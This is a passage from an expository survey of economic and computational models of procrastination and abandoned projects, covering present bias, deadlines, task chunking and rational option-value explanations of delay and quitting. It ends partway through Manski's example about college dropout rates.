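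In another version, a graduate student works up an idea, learns how good it is, and then either develops it or searches for a new one. O'Donoghue and Rabin give a numerical case in which trying an idea takes 20 units of effort, developing it takes 95, and β is 0.99. Both a time-consistent student and a naive one try between 15 and 16 ideas on average. The time-consistent student then develops the idea she has chosen, but the naive student does so only 48 per cent of the time. Otherwise, her bias of one per cent leaves her with no dissertation after around 300 units of effort spent searching. If trying ideas takes more effort than developing them, a naive student who searches at all settles too early for a poor idea, but she does finish.

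Some work goes stale, and anyone who stops must redo the first stage. This can help a naive person finish. On the project that takes four hours and then eight, she now finishes because a day off would mean repeating the four hours. In the patient case, the threshold for the last stage rises to β(2v + c)/(1 − β), which here is 42 hours. If the last stage takes 50 hours, however, she does the first four hours, takes a day off, thinks it reasonable to start again, and ends up repeating the same four hours every other day.

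### Deadlines, changing costs and news

A deadline can stop someone from repeatedly planning to do the work and then delaying it. Suppose the woman who has done four hours of work and has eight left must finish by day 30, and that the finished project gives her benefits worth an hour a day for a hundred days. On day 30 she weighs eight hours of work against benefits that feel like 87.5 hours, so she finishes the project, though present bias has delayed it.

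A person with present bias abandons a two-stage project with a firm deadline only if the last stage no longer seems worth the effort, and the work she wastes is then less than 1 − β times the work left. Degree courses and most paid work have deadlines. Mild present bias can explain why people hand things in at the last minute, but if someone drops a two-stage project with a firm deadline after doing half the work, either her bias is very strong or something else made her stop.

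Costs that vary from day to day also end the cycle of delay. If a colleague's help cuts the eight-hour stage to six for one day, the naive woman does it that day. But varying costs also make it sensible to wait when the cost is high, so it is harder to tell a procrastinator from someone with good reasons to wait. *Incentives for procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies an employer who cannot see how costly the work is for an employee on a given day. The employer can still design incentives that get a time-consistent employee to act at the right time, but often cannot do so for a procrastinator. The best incentives for procrastinators typically include a penalty that grows the longer they delay.

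The result also depends on how long "now" lasts. If the extra weight falls on the whole current week rather than just today, the loss from waiting is a week's benefit of seven hours, and the threshold rises from 7 hours to 49. The woman would then finish all three of the twelve-hour projects. O'Donoghue and Rabin don't specify the length of a period, so anyone who applies their threshold to real projects has to estimate it from other evidence.

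In the two-stage model she knows c, k and v from the start, so nothing she learns later can change her mind. When people don't know how long a job will take, they may delay because they hope it will be short. In *Motivated Procrastination*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy had people work over four weeks on a cumbersome task of unknown length. Those with more room for wishful thinking became more optimistic about the work ahead and put more of it off. This kind of delay comes from a mistaken belief about k, and it can occur even when β is 1.

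She also learns nothing about herself, even after years of half-finished projects. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, ask whether this is plausible. In their model, a person can learn exactly how present-biased she is, but only by spending a period thinking about it instead of working on the task. A time-consistent person does this whenever it would help her. A person with present bias may put off the thinking just as she puts off the work, and so never complete the task. If she discounts by the beta-delta formula, this happens only when the thinking has some drawback besides the lost period, such as the discomfort of admitting the problem. With other forms of present bias, in which her future selves also disagree with one another, she may put it off even without any such drawback.

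## Models of present-biased planning over many steps

In the two-stage project, a person can only start, finish or wait. Longer projects can often be completed in several ways, some of which leave most of the work until late. Kleinberg and Oren designed their graph model to cover projects of any structure. Its points stand for states of progress, and its arrows stand for actions, each requiring some effort. With it, they could ask which of all possible projects makes present bias most wasteful.

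### Planning again at every step

At each point the agent compares all the routes to the goal. She counts the cost of the next step in full, multiplies the cost of every later step by β, and picks the route with the lowest total. She takes one step along it and repeats the calculation from her new position. Kleinberg and Oren set δ to 1, and their agent is naive, so she always expects to follow the route she has just picked.

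Suppose her β is one half and she can choose among three routes. The steps take 16, 2 and 2 units of effort on route A, 8, 8 and 8 on route B, and 8, 2 and 16 on route C. Routes B and C share their first step. At the start, the three routes feel like 18, 16 and 17 units, so she sets out on B. After the first step, the rest of B feels like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C feels like 2 + 8 = 10, so she switches to C. Her total effort is 26 units, compared with 24 if she had stayed on B and 20 if she had taken A.

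This agent has to finish the task. Kleinberg and Oren let her quit by adding a reward at the goal, which she values at β times its full value from every point, even just before the last step. She quits when every remaining route seems to take more effort than the discounted reward is worth.

Their smallest example of abandonment is a path with two steps. The first step costs 1, the second costs 4, and the reward at the end is 7. The agent has a β of one half, so she counts future costs and rewards at half their value. At the start, the work feels like 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward like 3.5, so she takes the first step. The second step then feels like its full cost of 4, while the reward still feels like 3.5, so she quits, having lost 1. A time-consistent agent compares 5 with 7, then 4 with 7, and finishes. With these costs, anyone with a β below a third never starts, anyone with a β of at least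 four sevenths (about 0.57) finishes, and anyone in between takes the first step and then quits.

### A deadline halfway

Kleinberg and Oren also describe a student on a three-week course who has to complete two small projects, in whichever weeks she likes. A week costs her 1 with no project, because she still attends class, 4 with one project and 9 with both. Passing the course is worth 16, and her β is one half, so the reward always feels like 8. The table shows how her options feel at the start of each week if she has done neither project.

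| Week | No project this week | One project | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + half of 8 = 5 | 4 + half of 5 = 6.5 | 9 + half of 2 = 10 |
| 2 | 1 + half of 9 = 5.5 | 4 + half of 4 = 6 | 9 + half of 1 = 9.5 |
| 3 | Fails the course | Fails the course | 9, so she quits |

In the first week, she plans to do one project in each of the next two weeks, for a total effort of 9. In the second week, she decides to do both in the third. In the third week, doing both projects feels worse than losing the reward, so she drops the course.

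Her instructor can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of the second week. This deletes the point in the graph where two weeks have passed and she has done nothing. She still takes the first week off. In the second week, doing one project feels like a cost of 6 and doing both feels like 9.5, so she does one. In the last week she does the other at a cost of 4 and passes.

By the same arithmetic, students need a β of at least nine sixteenths (about 0.56) to finish without the deadline, but only a third to finish with it. The deadline also helps students with a β between nine sixteenths and three fifths, who would otherwise finish only by cramming both projects into the last week, at a total cost of 11. Students with a β below a third don't finish either way, but the deadline makes those with a β between a seventh and a third give up a week sooner.

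Economists call this choice reduction. It can't help a time-consistent agent who knows all her costs, but it can help someone with present bias more than a larger reward would. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of Alice, whose family offers her a euro to wash the car. The car gets dirtier as she waits, so the job costs her 0.02 euros on the first day and 0.02 more each day after that. Her β is a third. Each day, washing it the next day feels much less costly, so she waits, and on day 50 she gives up because from the next day on the job would cost more than the euro. With a deadline on day 16, she washes the car, since the job then costs 0.32 and the euro feels like 0.33. If the family instead accepts the job until day 100, offering more money only keeps her waiting longer, and on day 100 she won't do it for less than six euros.

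### How much work present bias can waste

Kleinberg and Oren measure waste by the cost ratio, which is the agent's total cost divided by the cost of the lowest-cost route. When the agent has to finish the task, this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of points in the graph, as Akerlof's parcel example shows. If waiting is free and the job's cost grows each day by a factor smaller than 1/β, a naive agent waits until the last day. With a β of one half and a factor of 1.9, a job that would have taken one hour on the first day takes about 613 hours ten days later.

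They then prove that every project with such extreme waste contains the shape of the parcel problem, which is a fan: a row of points, each joined to the next and all joined to one further point. In the parcel problem, the row is the successive mornings and the further point is the parcel sent. A graph contains a fan if one can produce the fan by merging neighbouring points, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and discarding whatever is left over. If the cost ratio grows with the size of the graph at any exponential rate or faster, large graphs must contain a fan whose row takes up at least a fixed fraction of their points.

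1. From each point on her route, find the true cost of the cheapest way to the goal, and measure it in powers of 1/β.
2. No step can raise this figure by more than one power. She accepts a step only if the cost of what lies beyond it, multiplied by β, is no greater than the cheapest way from where she stands.
3. If she ends up paying an enormous amount, she must have reached a point from which even the cheapest way is enormous. She has therefore climbed through every power in turn.
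4. Take the last point on her route at each power. The cheapest way to the goal from there never meets her later route, because every later point is more expensive to finish from. These unused ways out, which all lead to the goal, join the points of her route to it like the ribs of a fan.

Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, made the limit exact. If a graph contains no fan with k points in its row, where k is at least 2, the cost ratio is at most 1/β to the power k − 2, and some graphs reach that limit. Without a five-point fan, someone with a β of one half incurs at most eight times the lowest cost, and someone with a β of 0.9 at most 1.37 times. The ratio can therefore be very large only if a project offers many successive chances to finish at low cost that the agent passes up. A fan alone doesn't make the ratio large, since the costs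 also have to rise in the right way. Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2020), in *Present-Biased Optimization*, extended the model to other kinds of optimisation task and found an upper limit on the ratio in three of the four settings they studied, all except the original one.

The model also limits how much people's behavior can vary. Kleinberg and Oren show that if people with every β from 0 to 1 went through the same graph, they would take at most as many different routes as the graph has arrows. Each route corresponds to a range of β, so watching someone complete a project usually shows only the range their β lies in.

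### Agents who know about their bias

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies sophisticated agents on the same graphs as the naive agents above. Their total cost is at most 1/β times that of the lowest-cost route, however large the graph, so with a β of one half it is at most double. People who underestimate their bias lose this guarantee and can do as badly as fully naive people. Overestimating it is much safer, because the ratio is then at most 1 divided by the β they believe they have.

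A larger reward can nevertheless stop a sophisticated person from starting. Suppose her β is one half and the first stage of a project takes five hours. She can then finish by working six hours straight away, or by working one hour and leaving nine for later.

- With a reward worth 17 hours, she knows she would never do the nine hours, since they would count in full against 8.5. She would therefore take the six-hour way. From the start the project feels like 5 + 3 = 8, which is less than 8.5, and she begins.
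- With a reward worth 18 hours, she would do the nine hours when the time came. After the first stage, the longer way would feel like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the shorter like 6, so she would choose the longer. From the start the project now feels like 5 + 5 = 10, more than the 9 she feels she would gain, and she doesn't begin.

At 20 hours she begins again. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in some graphs the rewards that work fall into exponentially many separate ranges.

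When a project has rewards but no costs, a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one, as with the film coupon. A naive agent always collects at least a fraction β of the maximum possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may collect only an exponentially small fraction of it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a sophisticated agent can greatly improve her worst case by committing in advance to give up even a small fraction of the available steps.

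*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) models agents who have sunk-cost bias as well as present bias. Sunk-cost bias is a reluctance to stop because of what one has already put in. An agent who foresees her present bias but not her sunk-cost bias can run up exponentially large costs and still abandon the project. An agent who foresees both does reasonably well.

### Steady work towards a goal

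In a general graph, predicting what the agent will do requires simulating her step by step. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2023) narrows the problem to get a formula. The agent has a fixed number of days to reach a goal, such as thirty hours of exercise in a month, and receives a reward only if she reaches it. Progress of size Δ in one day takes Δ to the power α units of effort, with α above 1, so making the same progress in one day takes more effort than splitting it over two. She can't lose progress. She is still naive and plans afresh each day.

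When α is 2, a present-biased agent covers a fraction β/(n + β) of the remaining distance on a day with n days left after it. A time-consistent agent covers 1/(n + 1), so she does the same amount every day. The present-biased agent does too little at first and has more to do each day as the end approaches, unless she gives up before then.

Suppose a person has two days to finish one unit of work, for a reward of 0.8 that comes after the second day. Each day's cost is the square of the work done that day, and her β is one half, so she counts future costs and rewards at half their value. On the first day she plans to do a third of the work and leave two thirds. The plan feels like it costs 1/9 plus half of 4/9, or 0.33, and the reward feels like 0.4, so she does her third. On the second day the remaining work costs the full 4/9, or 0.44, but the reward still feels like 0.4, so she quits. A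 time-consistent person does half the work each day, at a total cost of 0.5, and gets the reward.

The same calculation for any β and any reward R shows who could quit like this.

1. If she does x on the first day, the project feels like x² + β(1 − x)². This is lowest when x = β/(1 + β), which leaves 1/(1 + β) for the second day.
2. At that x the project feels like β/(1 + β). She starts if this is no more than βR, so R must be at least 1/(1 + β).
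3. On the second day the work costs 1/(1 + β)². She finishes if this is no more than βR, so R must be at least 1/[β(1 + β)²].
4. She quits midway if R is large enough for her to start and too small for her to finish. Such rewards exist only if the amount in step 3 is larger than the amount in step 2, which means β(1 + β) < 1, or β² + β < 1.

The threshold for β is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. When β is 0.5, she starts and then quits if the reward is from 0.67 up to 0.89. Above the threshold, she either finishes or never begins, whatever the reward.

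Akagi and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists for any number of days. With α at 2, it falls slowly towards one half as the period gets longer, and their formula puts it at about 0.54 for a hundred days. The threshold depends much more on α than on the length of the period. If long days are only slightly harder, with α at 1.2, it lies between about 0.70 and 0.84, because the agent sees little harm in leaving most of the work until the end. If long days are very hard, it can fall towards 0.37. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025) cites field estimates of β between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. With α at 2, then, only people near the bottom of that range would quit partway, while with α at 1.2, people across a large part of it would. Anyone who blames present bias for an abandoned project with a deadline therefore needs to know how fast the burden of a day's work rises with the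 amount done.

The same paper adds ordinary discounting, with δ below 1. In the two-day case the condition for quitting becomes β + δβ² < 1, so a δ of 0.9 raises the value of β below which people quit from 0.618 to about 0.636. Someone who discounts the future leaves more work for the second day, when β shrinks the reward but not the effort. Discounting alone can't cause abandonment, because the condition never holds when β is 1. Akagi and Kurashima argue that earlier models simplified too much by fixing δ at 1. That simplification matters more for projects lasting months or years than for those lasting days, since a δ of 0.9 a day would shrink a reward a month away to about 4 per cent of its value.

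### Rewards that draw out unpaid work

Others can profit from an agent who starts a task and then quits. Albers and Kraft return to Alice, whose car wash now costs her 1 in effort. Her family, which only wants the car washed, offers her ten euros if she washes it and then cleans her room, which would cost her 6. With a β of 1/3, the plan feels like a cost of 1 + 6/3 = 3 and a gain of 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then costs the full 6, while the reward still feels like 3.33, so she stops. The family gets a clean car for nothing, whereas it would have had to offer three euros for the car wash alone.

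Computer scientists call such offers exploitative rewards. Akagi and colleagues ask when someone such as an employer could get more work from an agent by setting a goal that the agent will never reach. The table shows the most progress the agent makes under three schemes, calculated from their formulas for a hundred days, a total reward of 1 and an α of 2.

| β | One reward, for the highest goal she will reach | One reward, for a goal she won't reach | A hundredth of the reward each day |
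|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 4.47 |
| 0.4 | 4.49 | 5.26 | 6.32 |
| 0.6 | 9.98 | She never starts | 7.75 |
| 1 | 10 | She never starts | 10 |

With a β of 0.2, the agent works towards the unreachable goal for over ninety days, completes about 40 per cent of it, and gives up about a week before the end. She does 50 per cent more work than she would have done for a reward she could collect. With a β of 0.4, an unreachable goal adds about 17 per cent. Above the threshold of 0.54, it can't increase her work because she refuses any goal that she wouldn't finish.

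Small daily payments get far more work out of a strongly biased agent than the trick does, though the payer then has to pay. For someone with a β of 0.6, they work less well than a single payment at the end. With a distant reward, she discounts the reward and nearly all of the work alike, but with daily payments she weighs each day's work in full against money discounted by β. Akagi and colleagues find that when α is 2, a single payment is best for anyone with a β of at least 0.5, daily payments are best below about 0.41, and payments every few days are best in between.

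Akagi and Kurashima find that unreachable rewards motivate less work when δ is lower, because someone who cares little about the distant future does little work for a distant prize. The effect of these rewards also depends on the beta-delta formula. *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, 2025) treats time as continuous and replaces the formula with exponential or hyperbolic discounting. In that model, unreachable goals never increase progress, and splitting the reward more finely always does. Akagi and Kurashima say the reason for the difference is unclear, and that experiments should settle which model fits people better. Until then, advice about payment schedules depends on which discounting formula is assumed.

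### Designing tasks for such agents

Dividing a task into steps is the simplest way to help people finish it. Kleinberg and Oren imagine a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a task that takes 12 hours and brings a reward worth 16. A quarter of the people do the task if it comes in one piece. If it is split into four hours and then eight, half finish and nobody quits partway. With the best division into three steps, 63 per cent finish, and with the best into four, 71 per cent do. In general, the fraction who finish under the best division into k steps is (1 − c/r) to the power 1/k, where c is the total effort and r the reward.

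With an even split of six hours and then six, only 40 per cent finish. This is the reverse of O'Donoghue and Rabin's result for the two-stage project, in which a naive person completes a six-and-six split but, when the split is four and eight, does the first four hours and never the remaining eight. In their model she can always put the next stage off until tomorrow, so whether she finishes depends on the largest stage. Here she must take the next step now or give up. The first step should be small because the hardest moment comes at the beginning, when all the work is still ahead of her.

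Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, argue that steps can work as suggestions, even if nobody checks that the person follows them. The paper also gives methods for spreading the steps over many tasks, which a to-do list app could use.

Removing options is harder to get right, because the designer sometimes has to keep one that the agent will never take. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?*, describe a doctoral student whose β of 1/3 makes a degree worth 24 feel like 8. After a first project that takes 6 units of effort, she can finish in three ways.

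- The steady way has three more projects costing 2 each.
- The supervisor's way has one costing 1 and then one costing 6, which is the one her supervisor cares about.
- The slack way also begins with the project costing 1, but follows it with one of 3 and one of 7.

The student plans to take the steady way, which feels like 6 + 2 = 8. After the first project, the supervisor's way feels easier, at 3 against 3.33, so she switches. When she reaches the project of 6, the slack way feels easier, at 5.33, so she switches again. If the supervisor leaves her only the way he wants, it feels like 8.33 from the start and she never enrols. If he removes only the slack way, she enrols planning to take the steady way, switches once, and does the project he cares about. Kleinberg and Oren compare a similar case to someone who takes up the violin believing that she will become a concert violinist, and gets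 something worthwhile out of playing it less seriously. They point out that this kind of self-deception need not be anyone's fault.

Choosing which options to remove is computationally hard. Tang and colleagues and Albers and Kraft independently proved that deciding whether any set of deletions will get the agent to the goal for a given reward is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time and most computer scientists believe that none can. Albers and Kraft also show that, for a graph with 10,000 points, no fast method can guarantee a reward within 25 times the smallest that would work, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. It is also NP-complete to decide whether rewards can be placed along the way so that the agent reaches the goal without collecting any of them.

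Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find*, show that a designer who leaves the agent a single route can find the best one quickly. If the designer allows even one point where the agent has a choice, the problem becomes NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and the proof uses costs of very different sizes. A fast method exists when the costs are modest whole numbers and the number of choice points is small and fixed.

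Belova and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding a small set of deletions is hard even if the supervisor requires only one particular task. Trying every possible set works, but the time this takes grows steeply with the number of deletions allowed, and almost certainly no method avoids this in general.

In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor may add steps as well as delete them. In the paper's example, an engineer has a β of one half, so a reward worth 36 feels like 18. His team lead wants a full evaluation of the product, but every plan that includes it feels like 20 units of effort. She removes a quick shortcut, leaving an easier plan that feels like exactly 18, and adds a low-effort link from the first stage of that plan to the evaluation. He starts the easier plan. After its first stage, the rest of it feels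 like 12 and the route through the evaluation feels like 11, so he takes the link and finishes the evaluation.

The 2026 paper gives a fast method for finding the fewest such changes when the graph is close to a tree and the costs of its remaining routes take few different values. The problem is still hard for graphs only slightly more tangled than a tree, and the earlier paper showed that it is hard even when no route has more than eight steps. For a problem as small as the three-week course, an instructor can try each possible deadline.

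In nearly all of this work, the designer plans for a single agent and knows that agent's β. Kleinberg and Oren solved the problem for a group of people with different values of β, but only for dividing up a single task. They left open how to choose deadlines or remove options for such a group.

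## The case that delay and giving up are rational

Most models in which a person without present bias delays or quits come from work on firms and public investment, but the simplest cases need only a few lines of arithmetic and apply equally well to ordinary life.

### Waiting for a cheap day

Suppose a woman has to file a form within three days. Each morning she learns how much effort filing it would take that day, which is 2 if the day is quiet and 10 if it is busy. Quiet and busy days are equally likely, and each day is independent of the others. She does not discount the future, and missing the deadline would be far worse than filing on a busy day. Working backwards from the last day gives her best plan.

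1. On the third day she has to file, whatever it costs. Looking ahead from the second day, she expects this to cost 6.
2. On the second day she files if the cost is 2. If it is 10 she waits, because 6 is less than 10. Looking ahead from the first day, she therefore expects to pay 2 or 6 with equal odds, or 4 on average.
3. On the first day she files if the cost is 2 and waits if it is 10, because 4 is less than 10.

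She files on the first day half the time, on the second day a quarter of the time, and on the last day a quarter of the time. One time in eight she files on the last day at a cost of 10. Waiting has not raised her cost in that case, because filing on the first day would also have cost 10, but an observer would take her for a procrastinator. Her average cost would be 6 if she always filed on the first day. Waiting for a quiet day lowers it to 3, so the option value of the two extra days is 3.

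She also follows the plan she made on the first morning, which is to file on the first quiet day, or on the last day if no quiet day comes. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition, she delays but doesn't procrastinate.

With more than two possible costs, she accepts higher costs as the deadline approaches. If each day's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, she files on the first day only if the cost is below 3.75 and on the second only if it is below 5. On the last day she files whatever the cost. The completion hazard is 37.5 per cent on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third, and it rises only because she has fewer chances left.

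Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, solved the same problem for costs that drift, so that a high-cost day tends to be followed by another. Without a deadline, a time-consistent person acts once the cost falls below a fixed fraction of the reward. If she discounts at 5 per cent a year and the cost typically moves by 20 per cent a year, that fraction is about 54 per cent by their formula. If the cost moves by 40 per cent a year, the fraction is about 30 per cent, so she puts off even a task worth three times its cost because the cost may soon fall further.

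The highest cost she will accept rises as the deadline gets closer. Hyndman and Bisin also show that she never wants to bring the deadline forward. For the woman with the form, the expected cost would be 4 with a two-day deadline and 3 with a three-day deadline.

### A workload that grows towards the deadline

A form takes one sitting, but a student can spread a term paper over many days. Fischer (1999), in *Read This Paper Later*, treats the student's free time as an exhaustible resource, like the oil in a field. A student who owes R hours of work in T days has 24T − R hours of leisure, and she only has to decide when to use them. She would rather have leisure sooner than later, but each extra hour in a day is worth less to her than the one before, so she doesn't want to use it all at once. Her best plan satisfies

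u′(lₜ)δᵗ = λ

on every day when she does some work without working round the clock. Here lₜ is her leisure on day t, u′ is the value of one more hour of it, and λ is a constant. Because δᵗ shrinks with every day that passes, u′ has to grow, which means that she takes less leisure each day and works more. Her costs don't vary and no news arrives. Fischer calls this rising workload procrastination, although the student does just what she planned.

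The workload rises more steeply when the daily discount rate is higher or when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing a person is to have much more leisure on some days than on others, is higher. Leisure falls each day by roughly the product of the two. The table applies Fischer's condition to a student with 60 hours of work due in ten days and an elasticity of one.

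| Daily δ | Equivalent yearly discount rate | Hours worked on day 1 | Hours worked on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | About 5% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.996 | About 300% | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | About 3,800% | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.95 | Over 13 billion % | 1.6 | 9.9 |

Only the last of these students leaves her work until late by a teacher's standards. Fischer reports that the higher discount rates economists had estimated from real behaviour, such as purchases of household durables, were around 300 per cent a year, and studies of spending mostly put the elasticity at one or less. She concludes that the model explains the direction of student behaviour well, but that serious delay requires extreme impatience or an extreme tolerance for uneven days. She acknowledges that estimates from years of saving may not apply to how people divide up a week.

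The second of these routes can produce long delays. If an hour of leisure is worth the same to the student no matter how many she has already had that day, the slightest impatience makes her play for seven and a half days and then work day and night for the last two and a half. Few people care so little about sleep, but a student who minds all-nighters less than her classmates do will leave more of her work to the end, even if she is no more impatient than they are.

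Fischer adds several other causes that make leisure fall faster as the deadline approaches. If the work is unpleasant, the student has another reason to put it off. When an hour of writing is as unpleasant as the lost hour of leisure is valuable, leisure falls about twice as fast. A fixed effort to get started, or work that goes better in long sessions, has a similar effect. A student with several assignments does the one with the nearest deadline first, and in a survey of American students that Fischer cites, 61 per cent gave having too many other things to do as a reason for putting work off. Fischer also shows that a student with an easy part and a hard part due on the same day should do the easy part first, so doing this is not a sign of weak will. Most of these causes still act through the discount rate, so a patient student would delay much only if she disliked the work very strongly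 or needed a very large effort to start.

In the rational models, a student never delays when she would rather not. Yet in a survey by the psychologists Solomon and Rothblum, about half of the students said that procrastination was a moderate or worse problem for them, and 65 per cent wanted to procrastinate less on term papers. Fischer (1999), in *Read This Paper Even Later*, distinguishes two kinds of regret. On the night before the deadline, any student wishes that she had already done more, just as she wishes that the paper were shorter, and this reveals nothing about her preferences over time. But a student has a self-control problem if she predicts how she will work next term and wishes that she would work differently. A time-consistent student cannot have this wish, because she expects to work in the way she would choose now.

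The survey is weaker evidence than this reasoning requires. A student who tells a psychologist that she wants to procrastinate less may mean only that she wishes writing were less unpleasant, which involves no inconsistency. But if even some of the 65 per cent meant what Fischer takes them to mean, impatience alone cannot explain those students' delay.

### Paying to find out

Suppose a woman is thinking of restoring an old motorbike. Taking the engine apart would cost her £100, and only then would she learn whether the repair will cost £200 or £1,200, which are equally likely. The restored bike would be worth £700 to her, and a half-restored one would be worth nothing.

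If the repair turns out to cost 2, she pays it and ends up 4 ahead. If it turns out to cost 12, she stops and is 1 behind. Starting is therefore worth

½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5.

Half of the people who start this project abandon it, and all of them were right to start.

Suppose instead that she must promise to finish no matter what she finds inside the engine. In the bad case she would spend 13 on a bike worth 7 and lose 6, so starting is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1, and she doesn't start. The project is worth trying only because she can quit, and that option is worth 2.5 to her, the difference between 1.5 and −1.

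The 1 she has already spent should not affect her decision to stop, because she has lost it either way. Faced with a repair bill of 12, she ends up 1 behind if she stops and 6 behind if she finishes. Finishing the bike to avoid wasting the 1 would lose her another 5. The starting cost matters earlier, when she decides whether to open the engine. If it had been more than 2.5, she would not have tried.

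Kleinberg and Oren's smallest example of abandonment looks the same from outside, since the person again pays 1 and then stops. But she stops because of present bias, when she reaches a cost she knew about from the beginning. Before starting, she would be better off making a binding promise to finish, though she doesn't see the need for one, whereas the same promise would ruin the motorbike project.

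### News that only work brings, and news that comes by itself

If the woman could learn the cost of the repair for free, she would do better to wait. She would then strip the engine only in the good case and gain 2 on average instead of 1.5. But she can learn the cost only by opening the engine, so waiting doesn't help her. Whether a rational person starts early and often quits, or waits and then usually finishes, depends largely on whether they have to do some of the work to learn the cost or would learn it anyway.

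*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) studies a firm that will receive a known payoff once it finishes a project, such as a nuclear power station or a new drug, but doesn't know what finishing will cost. The firm can stop at any point but cannot recover what it has spent. Pindyck's rule is that the firm should invest as long as the expected cost of finishing is below a critical level.

Pindyck calls uncertainty about how hard the job will be technical uncertainty. The firm resolves it only by doing the work, so waiting teaches it nothing. This raises the critical level above the payoff. With no discounting, Pindyck's formulas put it at

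V × [1 + s²/(1 + s²)],

where s is the standard deviation of the total cost as a fraction of the expected cost. If s is one half, which he describes as not unusual, the firm should start a project that it expects to cost up to 20 per cent more than it will bring in. If s is 1, it should accept an expected cost 50 per cent above the payoff. It does so because it will stop if the bad possibilities come true. Once it has stopped it never resumes, since its estimate can't change while nobody is working.

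Prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm is building, and uncertainty about them lowers the critical level. In one of Pindyck's examples, a plant is worth 3.2 once built. It costs 3 to build today and will cost either 2 or 4 next year, with equal odds. Building now gains 0.2. If the firm waits and builds only if the cost falls, its expected gain is ½ × 1.2 = 0.6. The firm therefore puts off a project that is profitable today, as the woman with the form does on a busy day. A firm that halts work because prices have risen may resume when they fall, so a project that looks abandoned may only be paused.

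Pindyck compares technical uncertainty, which concerns the work itself, with uncertainty about prices. His example is a project with a payoff of 10, an interest rate of 5 per cent and a spending limit of 2 per year. With no uncertainty, the firm builds only if the expected cost is below 8.9. Technical uncertainty with a standard deviation as large as the expected cost raises that threshold to 13.8. Prices that vary by 20 per cent a year lower it to 4.9, so the payoff has to be about twice the expected cost before the firm builds. He concludes that uncertainty will usually discourage large industrial projects but may encourage research, where most of the uncertainty is technical.

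### Research that may come to nothing

In research, the payoff is often as uncertain as the cost. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, examine a project funded in stages. It brings no benefit until the last stage is done, but each stage reveals more about how large that benefit will be. At every point, the person in charge can continue or stop for good.

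Paying for another stage brings the project closer to completion and gives the funder information, and either can be a reason to pay. An oil company may pay for a seismic survey of a field it expects to be unprofitable, because the survey is cheap and might show otherwise. If the funder had to commit to the whole project at the start, it should go ahead only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Because it can reconsider after each stage, it should be more willing to begin, and the less certain the benefit is, the more willing it should be.

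Roberts and Weitzman give an exact rule for one case. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the benefit that the funder currently expects, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit. Assume that the benefit follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, so that when half the cost remains, half the uncertainty does. The funder should then carry on as long as

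C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least μ.

If a project will cost 10 to finish and there is no uncertainty, the funder should continue only if the benefit is at least 10. With a σ of 5, an expected benefit of 7.9 is enough, and with a σ of 10, 3.0 is enough. With a σ of 15, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is −3.2, meaning that the finished product would on average do more harm than good. This is because the funder can stop once it becomes clear that the benefit is negative, so it would never finish a harmful product. Under these assumptions, at least 58 per cent of projects at that cut-off are abandoned, but a funder would gain nothing by refusing to start them.

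The rule assumes that uncertainty shrinks in step with the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly because it gives a simple answer, and they report that earlier researchers disagreed about whether uncertainty falls faster or more slowly than that. If most of the uncertainty disappears in the first stages, a trial run is more attractive and quitting happens early. If the important facts emerge only at the end, the funder has to spend most of the money before learning whether to stop.

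### Enrolling as an experiment

Manski (1988; journal version 1989) argues in *Schooling as Experimentation* that students cannot know before enrolling whether they are able to finish college or will find it worth the effort. Enrolling is therefore an experiment in which they pay to find out, and dropping out is one possible result.

In his simplest model, a school leaver compares working, enrolling and graduating, and enrolling and dropping out. Call their values to her V_w, V_c and V_d, with V_c the highest and V_d the lowest, and call her chance of graduating P. She should enrol if

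P × V_c + (1 − P) × V_d ≥ V_w,

which means that P has to be at least (V_w − V_d)/(V_c − V_d). In a fuller version she discovers after enrolling how much effort graduating would take, and she stays only if that effort is worth no more than V_c − V_d. This has the same structure as the motorbike, with the first term in place of opening the engine.

Manski's main conclusion concerns dropout rates, which politicians and educators often use to judge colleges and student aid. Suppose working is worth 100, graduating 120 and dropping out 80, so enrolling makes sense for anyone with at least an even chance of graduating. Among 200 school leavers, 100 have a 90 per cent chance of graduating and 100 have a 45 per cent chance. Only the first group enrols, and ten of them drop out, a dropout rate of 10 per cent.

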